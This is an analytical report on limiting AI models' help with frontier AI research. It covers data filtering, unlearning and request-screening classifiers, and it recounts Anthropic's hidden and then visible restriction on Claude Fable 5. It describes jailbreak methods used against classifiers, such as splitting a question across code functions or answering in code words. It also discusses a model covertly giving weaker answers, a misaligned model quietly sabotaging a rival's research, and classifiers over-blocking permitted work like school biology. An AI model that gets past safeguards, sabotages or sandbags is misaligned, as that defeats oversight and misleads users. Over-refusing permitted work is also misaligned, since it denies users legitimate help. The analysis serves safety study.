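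The likely reason is that most of what a Rust programmer knows isn't about Rust. Loops, functions and data structures appear in every other language in the training text, and the filter left all of those alone. (The figures cover only Rust, so they can't show whether the model's Python got worse.)

A chess experiment is a purer example of the same thing. Marosi and Antal trained small models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. They then showed the models positions with a king in check and asked them to rank the legal replies. The models had still learned enough about good moves to rank the player's actual reply first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

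Filtering still gave more protection than unlearning, which edits the model afterwards. Chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to pick it up as models that had learned it and then lost it. But Marosi and Antal describe that protection as a delay, and they found that the better a model gets at everything else, the less data it needs to fill the gap. If that holds for commercial models, the effect of filtering would be easier to undo in next year's more capable models.

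### Which text teaches AI research

Everything from here through the discussion of reinforcement learning is inferred from these stand-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, with attacking and defending computer systems as its example. AI research and general coding seem to be similarly intertwined.

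A developer would probably have to label at least five kinds of material:

| Material | What it teaches about AI research | What else it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on training large models | which designs, data mixtures and settings worked | statistics and experimental method, but little programming |
| Libraries for training runs | how to split a model across many chips and recover from crashes | networking, testing, handling errors, organising a large program |
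| Kernel code | how to keep an AI chip busy | managing memory and parallel work, as in games and weather forecasting |
| Bug reports and discussions about those libraries | why runs stall or go wrong | how to debug any system with many machines |
| Machine learning courses and tutorials | how a training loop works | how a shop can predict next month's orders |

Research papers are the easiest kind of text to remove from training data. They look different from other text, they contain findings that took expensive experiments to make, and a model trained without them would be almost as useful to a web developer. They are also the easiest to put back, because a user can paste them into the prompt. But knowledge of the papers may not be what a model lacks. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, the model still couldn't match the method's results.

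Libraries and kernels are harder. A typical training script reads a settings file, checks that the data exists, opens a log, starts a process on each machine, saves its progress every hour and tries again if a disk fails. Perhaps a dozen of its lines run the model, compute the loss and update the weights. Dropping the whole file to remove those lines would also remove a good example of ordinary software engineering.

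A token filter could target only the dozen lines, so it seems better suited to code than a document filter. But blanking out those lines would leave a broken program, and a model trained on thousands of broken programs might write them too. Leaving the lines readable but not training the model to predict them avoids this, though the model might work out what they do from the code around them.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much AI research material a typical training set contains, or of how much ordinary programming a model learns from it. The biology classifier gives a rough idea of the likely errors. Suppose 1% of the documents are about frontier AI research (an invented figure), and a classifier finds 98% of them with a precision of 44%. It would remove 2.2% of all documents, including 1.2% that are harmless. The harmless documents removed would be a small share of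 the total, but they would be concentrated in everyday machine learning.

AI research would also be easier to relearn than biology. O'Brien and colleagues were counting on a good dataset of hazardous science being hard to assemble. Anyone can download thousands of AI papers and the full code of several training libraries, and a rival AI company also has its own code. Filtering AI research out of a model with public weights would therefore do little to hinder the rivals it was meant to stop.

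### Why reinforcement learning may bring the skill back

A filter can remove documents from a model's training data, but a coding model also learns through reinforcement learning, where there are no documents to remove because the model practises by writing the solutions itself.

To build a good general coding model, a developer would train it to speed up slow programs, find bugs in systems that run on many machines, and follow unfamiliar documentation. An engineer with a stalled training run needs help with all three. The developer could therefore remove every exercise that mentions a neural network and still teach the model much of what the engineer needs. The chess models learned good replies to check from games that contained no checks, which suggests that a lot of skill could transfer from general coding to AI research.

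There is a decent argument that filtering could still hold back skills a model almost never gets right, such as writing kernels for a chip with few public examples. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model sometimes gets right. If a model has 64 attempts at a task and succeeds once in 50 attempts on average, there is a 73% chance that at least one works and training has something to reinforce. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is 0.6%. Filtering would do much less to hold back debugging and optimisation, because ordinary code teaches these well enough for the model to succeed sometimes.

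Published experiments don't settle this. Roland and colleagues list the effect of later training as an open question and think it could strengthen or erode the separation. A developer could try routing at this stage too, by letting exercises that resemble AI research change only a removable set of weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses routing during reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion weights, but to remove bad habits rather than a skill. The developer would still have to decide which exercises resemble AI research, and speeding up a matrix program would remain hard to label.

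### Deciding early and keeping two models

Labelling takes little computing. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training did. Discovering that the labels were wrong takes much more, because a developer must first train a model on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

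Small trial runs could help a developer learn which material ordinary programming needs. Marosi and Antal trained models with up to 1 billion weights and used them to predict, fairly accurately, how much the same kind of filtering would delay several skills in a model with 7 billion. But models that small can't do AI research, so the trials would provide little evidence about whether filtering removes the ability to help with it.

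A developer that wants to restrict only outsiders also needs an unfiltered model for its own staff. Claude writes most of Anthropic's production code, and if Anthropic had only a filtered model, it would slow its own research along with everyone else's. That would come close to what Jeremy Howard asked for.

Training two models from scratch could double the cost, adding another 90 days to the hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 chips. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first, then training a copy for trusted users on the missing material. At the rate of the Rust experiment, this would take about 12 days and leave the copy slightly weaker. Selective Gradient Masking would produce both versions in one run. If its 5–6% compute penalty stayed the same at this scale, which nobody has tested, it would add about five days.

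Either way, the company still has a model that can do everything it has kept from its customers, and it has to guard those weights as carefully as if it had never filtered anything. It gains a second set of weights that would do less harm if lost or even published, but that may not be worth much to a company that never intends to publish its weights.

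## Tests of classifiers that screen requests

A developer that keeps its weights private can screen requests with a classifier instead of changing the model, as Anthropic does. Screening then harms general coding only when the classifier blocks an allowed request, so the harm depends on how often that happens and to whom.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a classifier for AI research requests. The best-documented systems screen for requests about weapons, where restricted and allowed requests differ much more than they do in AI research. Far more customers have an innocent reason to ask how to split a matrix product across several chips than to ask how to make a chemical weapon.

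### How a screening system works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in four steps:

1. A probe, which is a very simple formula, scores the model's internal activity while the model reads the request and writes its answer.
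2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model (the classifier) reads the request and the answer together and gives its own score.
3. The system combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold.
4. If the result is above the threshold, the system acts.

The probe is cheap because it reuses numbers that the model has already computed. It calculates

z = W·ψ + b,

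where ψ is the list of numbers that all the model's layers produce for one token, and W and b are fixed after training. For an open model with 27 billion weights, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion.

A single odd token can get a high score by chance, so the system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens. Training the probe is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same harmless question and only one goes on to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's averaged score. The highest-scoring tokens therefore count most, and a harmless opening hardly counts.

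The classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, with extra training for this job. For any exchange that reaches it, the final score is

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1 (invented scores), the result is 1.2. A threshold of 1 would stop this exchange, and a threshold of 2 would let it through.

When a classifier flags a request, the system can block it, use a fallback, or answer anyway and warn the user or the developer's staff. The harm from a mistaken flag depends on which of these the system does. With a fallback, the user gets a slightly worse answer, whereas a block can end an agent's whole job.

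### Constitutional Classifiers

The system grew out of an earlier one, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested at length in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It is named after its "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted topics in plain English. A language model writes example requests and answers for every topic, and software then translates and rewords them and adds known tricks for getting past safeguards. The classifiers learn from the results. To change the rules, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

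Including examples of permitted topics improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

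An updated version of the prototype, limited to chemical weapons, was much more usable. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It stopped over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's own training. Automated attacks are a weaker test than the months of human effort against the prototype.

### The 2026 successor

Later attackers found two weaknesses in the original design, which judged requests and answers separately. They could split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and tell the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A classifier that reads the request and answer together is harder to fool in these ways.

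Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
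| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. A developer could therefore add a similar screen for AI research requests without making its model noticeably more expensive to run.

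There is weaker evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it had been as vulnerable as the system in the row above, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that other system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

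The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic, during which the system recorded which requests it would have refused. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so 0.05% is close to the false-positive rate. A classifier can therefore screen requests without affecting the vast majority of customers, at least when the restricted subject is weapons.

Disguising a weapons question also tends to make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. A rival AI company may avoid this drop in quality because it can ask for its matrix program in ordinary technical language.

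### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year probing Claude for nuclear risks, then gave the company a list of signs that separate these conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic based the classifier on this list and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

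The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2%, and its only errors were the 5.2% of worrying prompts that it missed. If p is the share of worrying prompts in the test, then 1 − 0.052p = 0.962 and p is about 73%, which is far higher than in real traffic.

Finding zero false positives also doesn't rule out a true false-positive rate of a few percent. Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless requests would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 37,000 of every million harmless requests.

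The classifier made mistakes when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A later step that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly classified these as harmless. That works well for a system that alerts staff, but a gate has to allow or block each request before the customer gets an answer.

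### Why rare requests are hard to screen

Even a very low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones if restricted requests are rare enough. The numbers here are illustrative. Of 1,000,000 requests, 200 are restricted, and the classifier has a recall of 90%:

| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted requests caught | 180 | 180 |
| Allowed requests flagged | about 1,000 | about 100 |
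| Precision | about 15% | about 64% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.99% |
| Chance of a false flag in a session of 200 requests | about 18% | about 2% |

Precision is the number of restricted requests caught divided by all the flags, so on the left it is 180 / 1,180. In general,

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and q is the share of requests that are restricted. When q is tiny, even a small f dominates the result.

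A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.98% of the time, making it more accurate than the useful classifier on the left. Readers can therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure, like the 96% for the nuclear classifier, unless they also know the mix of requests in the test.

The last row matters most for coding because an agent may send hundreds of requests during one job. If each allowed request has a 0.1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 200 requests is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, and each one could interrupt the job. The same rate would hardly bother someone asking single questions.

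These rates are realistic for a good weapons classifier, since 0.05% falls between them. Anthropic first estimated that its restriction on frontier LLM development would flag 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million, which is close to the 280 in the right-hand column. But that estimate doesn't show how many of the flags would be correct.

### Who gets the false alarms

A classifier's errors fall mostly on people whose allowed work resembles the restricted work, so the average error rate across all customers can be low while the rate for this group is high.

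The chemical weapons classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of general traffic, but 3.4% of conversations about chemistry that the model itself had not refused. They flagged 1.5% of chemistry exam questions in a fairly easy set and 26% in a graduate-level one. The probe in the newer system also flagged more harmless science than the separate classifiers did.

Claude Fable 5, which launched with very broad biology screening, showed the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. In a small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the model blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and none of the 45 questions on maths, philosophy and econometrics.

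For AI research, the neighbouring group is everyone who does everyday machine learning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* comes from a developer who runs a small travel app and trained a model to sort its search results. That work is far from frontier research, but its code has a training loop, a loss and a dataset, as the rival's does.

Suppose 10,000 of the million requests involve everyday machine learning, and 900 of the 1,000 false flags fall on them. Customers making those requests face a false-positive rate of 9%, and everyone else faces about 0.01%. A web developer who makes 200 requests in a session has a 2% chance of being interrupted. The travel app's developer is almost certain to be interrupted in a session of the same length, if errors within the group are independent. But similar requests tend to get similar scores, so in practice some of these customers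 would be interrupted constantly and others never.

Training a classifier to detect one kind of harm can make it flag others. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained open models to answer whether a conversation was about a cyberattack. The models then also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even though the question in the prompt was only about cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions fixed most of this. A classifier trained to recognise frontier LLM development could similarly learn to flag anything that involves training a model.

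The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on many allowed requests that closely resemble restricted ones, but this also has limits. For their updated system, Sharma and colleagues left out one set of supposedly harmless examples because they were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. The same problem could arise in AI research, where the classifier most needs allowed examples that look restricted.

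### Moving the threshold

A developer can reduce false positives by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier then misses more restricted requests. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as an increase in refusals of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of real multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

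The two columns of the earlier table both assume 90% recall, so going from the left one to the right one takes a better classifier. A simple model shows what happens if the developer only moves the threshold. Suppose the scores of allowed and restricted requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages g standard deviations apart. With the threshold t standard deviations above the average for allowed requests,

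false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t) and recall = Φ(g − t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. A recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a gap of 4.37. The second row has a smaller gap, to represent a subject in which restricted and allowed requests look more alike:

| Gap between averages | Recall at 0.1% false positives | Recall at 0.01% false positives | False positives needed for 90% recall |
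|---|---|---|---|
| 4.37 | 90% | 74% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 46% | 24% | 4.3% |

With the smaller gap, the developer can miss more than half of the restricted requests or wrongly flag about 43,000 allowed requests per million, and no threshold avoids both kinds of error. Real scores don't follow neat bell curves. Nobody has published the gap for AI research, but it is probably smaller than the gap for weapons.

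Only a better classifier or a better rule can widen the gap, and Anthropic has made progress on both in other subjects. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. It then rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and the research requests that Anthropic wanted to keep restricting.

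Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because it involves code. Fable 5.1 also screens cybersecurity requests with a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic changed the rule so that the model may look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. This rule is easier to apply than one about a customer's intentions because the difference is visible in the request. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, though more than the less capable Opus 5. AI research requests have few such visible markers, apart from code for unusual chips.

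A classifier may flag more ordinary coding requests if users are told about it. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said it had first hidden its restriction on frontier LLM development because "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Customers who can see when a request is flagged can reword it until it gets through, and the developer may respond by flagging a wider range of wordings. Anthropic said hidden safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives, but it soon decided that hiding them had been the wrong choice.

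### What human labellers would have to agree on

Measuring a classifier's recall or precision on AI research requests requires a set of requests that people have labelled as restricted or allowed. There seems to be no such public set, and so no published figure for how often labellers agree. Researchers have built classifiers that pick out AI papers from a scientific archive, but these sort papers by subject. A classifier that screens requests must also distinguish frontier research from everyday machine learning.

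Disagreement between the experts who label requests limits how well any classifier can appear to do. Suppose two experts label the same 1,000 requests about machine learning. Each marks 100 as restricted, but only 60 of these are the same. They agree on 920 requests, but two people who each marked 100 at random would agree on about 820. The experts' agreement is therefore only 56% of the way from chance to perfect, a measure called Cohen's kappa. A classifier that copied the first expert exactly would have a recall and a precision of 60% by the second expert's labels.

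Data from other subjects could make up for some of the shortage of examples. Martin and Roger found that training a model on cyberattack conversations improved its ability to spot dangerous actions by AI agents 75% as much as training directly on that task would have. But a classifier can't learn from another subject's examples which requests for help with frontier AI research Anthropic wants it to flag.

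More capable classifiers may not solve the problem either. In chemistry, Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on exam questions while catching the same share of attacks, and concluded that the small ones were mostly too weak at chemistry. A larger classifier would also interpret a matrix program better, but neither it nor a human labeller could determine from the text alone whether the weather service or the rival had sent the program.

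## Anthropic's restrictions in use, June to December 2026

Anthropic can't tell from the text alone who sent a matrix program, but on 9 June 2026 it began screening such requests on Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy. The first version of the restriction lasted about two days. Its replacement is still running in December and now covers four models.

### The hidden version of 9 June

Fable 5 launched with new safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier LLM development. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests in the first three areas and that users would know whenever this happened. Anthropic described the fourth safeguard in the 319-page system card and said there that it would be invisible.

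Fable 5 answered flagged requests in this fourth area itself, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful. Its methods included steering, adapters, and altering the prompt before it reached the model. In a passage that Willison quoted, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to a longer excerpt in thezvi, it expected that the model's behaviour would otherwise hardly change and that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

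Anthropic suppressed AI research skill itself in one of the world's strongest models, so measurements of the effect would be more useful than experiments on Korean or Rust. There seem to be no published figures on how much weaker the answers became or whether the ordinary code in them got worse.

Anthropic did report one result, in the system card's section on model welfare. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model. So at least some ways of suppressing the skill damaged the model's reasoning more generally, as some edits to small open models did. The version that Anthropic launched caused no increase in apparent distress, but that check did not cover the model's code. Any damage should also have been limited to flagged requests, because the safeguard was off for all others.

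### Two days of criticism

The criticism began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*) reported that it came from supporters of open models, who often disagree with Anthropic, and from AI safety experts, who usually don't.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, argued that the policy strongly supported the view that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to develop an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" whenever somebody used AI to study Alzheimer's disease.

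Neyshabur's example falls outside the category as Anthropic worded it, because a model for studying Alzheimer's disease isn't a frontier language model. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 couldn't check whether the classifier's decision matched that wording.

By 11 June Anthropic had backed down. It apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic also said that programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal. It warned in its statement to Goldman that "users may experience more false positives" while it refined the classifiers.

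This was roughly what Lambert had asked for. On launch day, Lambert had wondered in Interconnects why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier to pass AI research requests to a weaker model. After the change, Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but wrote that this didn't fully repair the broken trust. thezvi was more forgiving, and considered the restriction legitimate even if Anthropic's motive was partly competitive. In thezvi's view, the serious mistake was hiding the restriction, which Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours.

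Shortly after the visible restriction began, Fable 5 went offline for an unrelated reason. On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and nearly all the public's experience of the visible restriction dates from then.

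### The case for hiding it, and the case against

Anthropic hid the restriction because customers can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough to withstand that would have delayed the launch. Anthropic had been focusing mostly on the cybersecurity safeguards, and in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them.

The argument has some force, because a rival that had seen only Fable 5's weakened answers might not realise they had been weakened.

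A well-funded rival could probably detect the hidden weakening. It could ask Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to speed up the same training program, measure the results, and get suspicious if the stronger model did no better. Anthropic had also published that it was doing this, so such a rival would know to look. A university group with one graduate student on the problem would be much less likely to run that test, so hidden weakening seems most likely to fool the people Anthropic had least reason to worry about.

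Lambert also objected that Anthropic treated its areas of concern inconsistently. If hiding a safeguard makes it harder to defeat, biological weapons would seem the obvious place to hide one. Anthropic explained that it wanted to launch quickly, but this only partly explains the difference, because a hidden safeguard in biology would presumably have been quicker to build too.

Anthropic's safeguard also affected AI researchers more than the share of altered requests suggests. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it alters 1 in 100 of a researcher's requests, that an altered request gets a bad answer half the time, and that an ordinary request gets one 5% of the time. Out of 100 requests, the researcher can expect 0.5 bad answers from the safeguard and 4.95 from the model's normal mistakes. The safeguard causes only about one in eleven of the bad answers, but the researcher has to consider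 it as a possible cause of all of them.

Safety researchers could have reached false conclusions, which is worse than wasting time. For example, a team might train a model to find out whether certain data makes it lie. If Fable 5 had written a slightly worse training script for them, the team might have found no effect and concluded that the data was harmless. With a visible fallback, the team knows that Opus wrote the script and can check it more carefully.

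Outside evaluators would have had the same difficulty. If Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had run their two research projects on Fable 5 during its first two days, instead of on Opus 4.8, they couldn't have told whether the poor results came from the model or the safeguard. The refusals in TasteVal didn't cause this confusion because they were visible, so the testers could leave out the refused problem.

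Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Safety researchers worry about models that deliberately underperform while appearing to help, and Fable 5 briefly did something similar. The difference is that Anthropic chose this behaviour and disclosed it in advance, though in a place where few customers would look.

Another of Anthropic's reasons for the restriction is that a misaligned Claude could do a lot of harm by quietly undermining research at another leading AI company. Anthropic points out in the system card that the restriction gives such companies less incentive to use Fable 5 for important research, which leaves the model fewer opportunities to undermine it. Anthropic counts this, together with the terms of service, as a moderate protection. This is a sensible reason to restrict the help, but it fit poorly with a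 safeguard that quietly weakened those companies' research by design.

Hidden safeguards also deprive the developer of complaints about mistakes. One early user of the visible version reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the maths in a published machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 did good work, and the user wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. Under the hidden version, Anthropic wouldn't have heard about this mistake from the user.

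### What the 0.03% estimate can prove

Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-positive rate across all traffic (taken to mean requests) couldn't have been much above 0.03%. If the estimate was accurate, the hidden version affected very few of Anthropic's customers and was very unlikely to affect someone running a web shop.

The estimate is less reassuring for the organisations where the flags were concentrated. Their experience depends on how much of the traffic they produce, which Anthropic didn't give. Suppose all the flags fell on them:

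| Affected organisations' share of all traffic | Share of their own requests affected |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 1% |

If these organisations, fewer than 0.1% of the total, were otherwise ordinary customers, they would produce about 0.1% of traffic, and the safeguard would alter almost a third of their requests. But companies that train models tend to use AI heavily, so they probably produced more traffic than that, which would put them further down the table. Even if the safeguard altered only 1% of their requests, an agent that sent 200 in a day would get two weakened answers on average, with no indication of which ones.

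The estimate also can't show how well the classifier worked. If q is the share of requests that are restricted, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, all it gives is

rq + f(1 − q) = 0.0003,

which is one equation with three unknowns. These three invented classifiers all fit it:

| Restricted requests per million | Restricted requests caught | Allowed requests flagged | Recall | Precision |
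|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 120 | 90% | 60% |
| 200 | 10 | 290 | 5% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 10% | 100% |

The same 0.03% could describe any of the three. The first is a good classifier, the second is nearly useless, and the third never affects legitimate customers but misses nine out of ten restricted requests.

The estimate also doesn't apply to the visible version. Anthropic made the estimate for a safeguard that it could keep narrow because nobody could see it, and then warned that false positives might rise. The later help pages describe the frontier LLM development classifiers as narrow but give no number.

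Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback at launch, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects. None of these came from the frontier LLM development safeguard, which didn't trigger fallbacks at that point. All the interruptions that customers could see came from the cybersecurity, biology and distillation safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, told followers that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Goldman.

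### The same weights with and without safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a convenient natural experiment. They have the same weights, so any real difference between their scores must come from the safeguards. Opus 4.8 provides the other comparison, since it is the weaker model that a developer could have sold instead. Anthropic published coding scores for all three on these tests:

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Fable 5, safeguards on | Opus 4.8 |
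|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs, larger changes) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The safeguards lowered scores on the two bug-fixing tests by half a point or less. On the harder test, Fable 5 kept nearly all of its 11-point lead over Opus 4.8. None of the edits or filters tried on other models has preserved this much coding ability in a model this strong. This is unsurprising because the safeguards have no effect on the model unless a classifier is triggered.

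The Terminal-Bench results are less favorable. A safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 completed them. If those attempts had been typical, handing them to a model that scores 5.3 points lower would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3). The actual drop was 3.7 points. Perhaps the flagged tasks were especially hard for Opus 4.8, or perhaps a model does worse when it takes over halfway through. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since the test has only 89 tasks, with five attempts at each.

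Those interruptions probably had nothing to do with AI research. Anthropic published these scores on 9 June, when the frontier LLM development safeguard weakened answers instead of using fallback. When it revised the system card two days later, it didn't list rerunning the test among its changes. The cybersecurity safeguards are the most likely cause, since commands for fixing a computer closely resemble commands for breaking into one. Anthropic didn't report a Fable 5 score on another coding test, ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, because its cybersecurity classifiers block the whole task.

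Any damage the hidden safeguard did to ordinary bug fixing must have been small, because Fable 5's scores include the effect of its safeguards. However, these tests contain mostly ordinary software, which is unlikely to trigger a classifier for AI research. A test of everyday machine learning work would be much more informative. The scores also predate the visible version of the safeguard, which Anthropic expected to make more mistakes.

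Anthropic ran its own AI research tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, which suited its aim of finding out how dangerous the model could be. As a result, there is no matching measurement of how much research assistance remains with the safeguards on.

One of those tests does suggest how much a customer could lose from a fallback. The model has to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the average speedup over about 30 attempts. Mythos 5 reached 69.61 times the original speed and Opus 4.8 reached 32.64. If the classifier sent this whole task to Opus 4.8, the customer's training program would run at a little under half the speed it would reach with Mythos 5. But the task involves a small model, and there's no published evidence that the classifier would flag it.

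Some of that gap also looks easy to close, because a customer could tell Opus 4.8 to keep working. It usually stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and rated the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to the best by Opus 4.7, an older model that averaged 50.67.

The closest Anthropic came to testing Fable 5 itself on AI research was FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems. Some are machine learning research, such as designing a new optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model's weights), and others involve building a database server or improving a compiler. Each attempt can last 20 hours. Fable 5 came first with a score of 2.12, ahead of the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which scored 3.26 (lower is better). So the safeguards didn't reduce Fable 5 to the fallback model's level on the set as a whole. There is no Mythos 5 score for comparison, and no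 separate result for the research problems.

Epoch AI tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and TasteVal included Fable 5.1, but neither compared its results with those of a Mythos model. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing Fable and Mythos on AI research. Such a test would most directly measure what the restriction withholds, and anyone with access to both models could run it.

An outside team would first have to find out which version of Mythos it had. Anthropic describes the Mythos it uses for internal tests as the model without safeguards, but customers get a slightly different version. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 relaxes "certain" safeguards for vetted organisations. It named those for life sciences and, in the near future, cybersecurity, but not those for frontier LLM development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)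 likewise invites applications from organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. A vetted organisation's version of Mythos may well still decline to help with distributed training.

### A stricter classifier in July and a looser one in August

Anthropic changed two of Fable 5's other classifiers in opposite directions over the summer. Both changes illustrate problems that the frontier LLM development classifier may also face.

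The July change was in cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and considered the work routine defence. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during "routine coding and debugging tasks".

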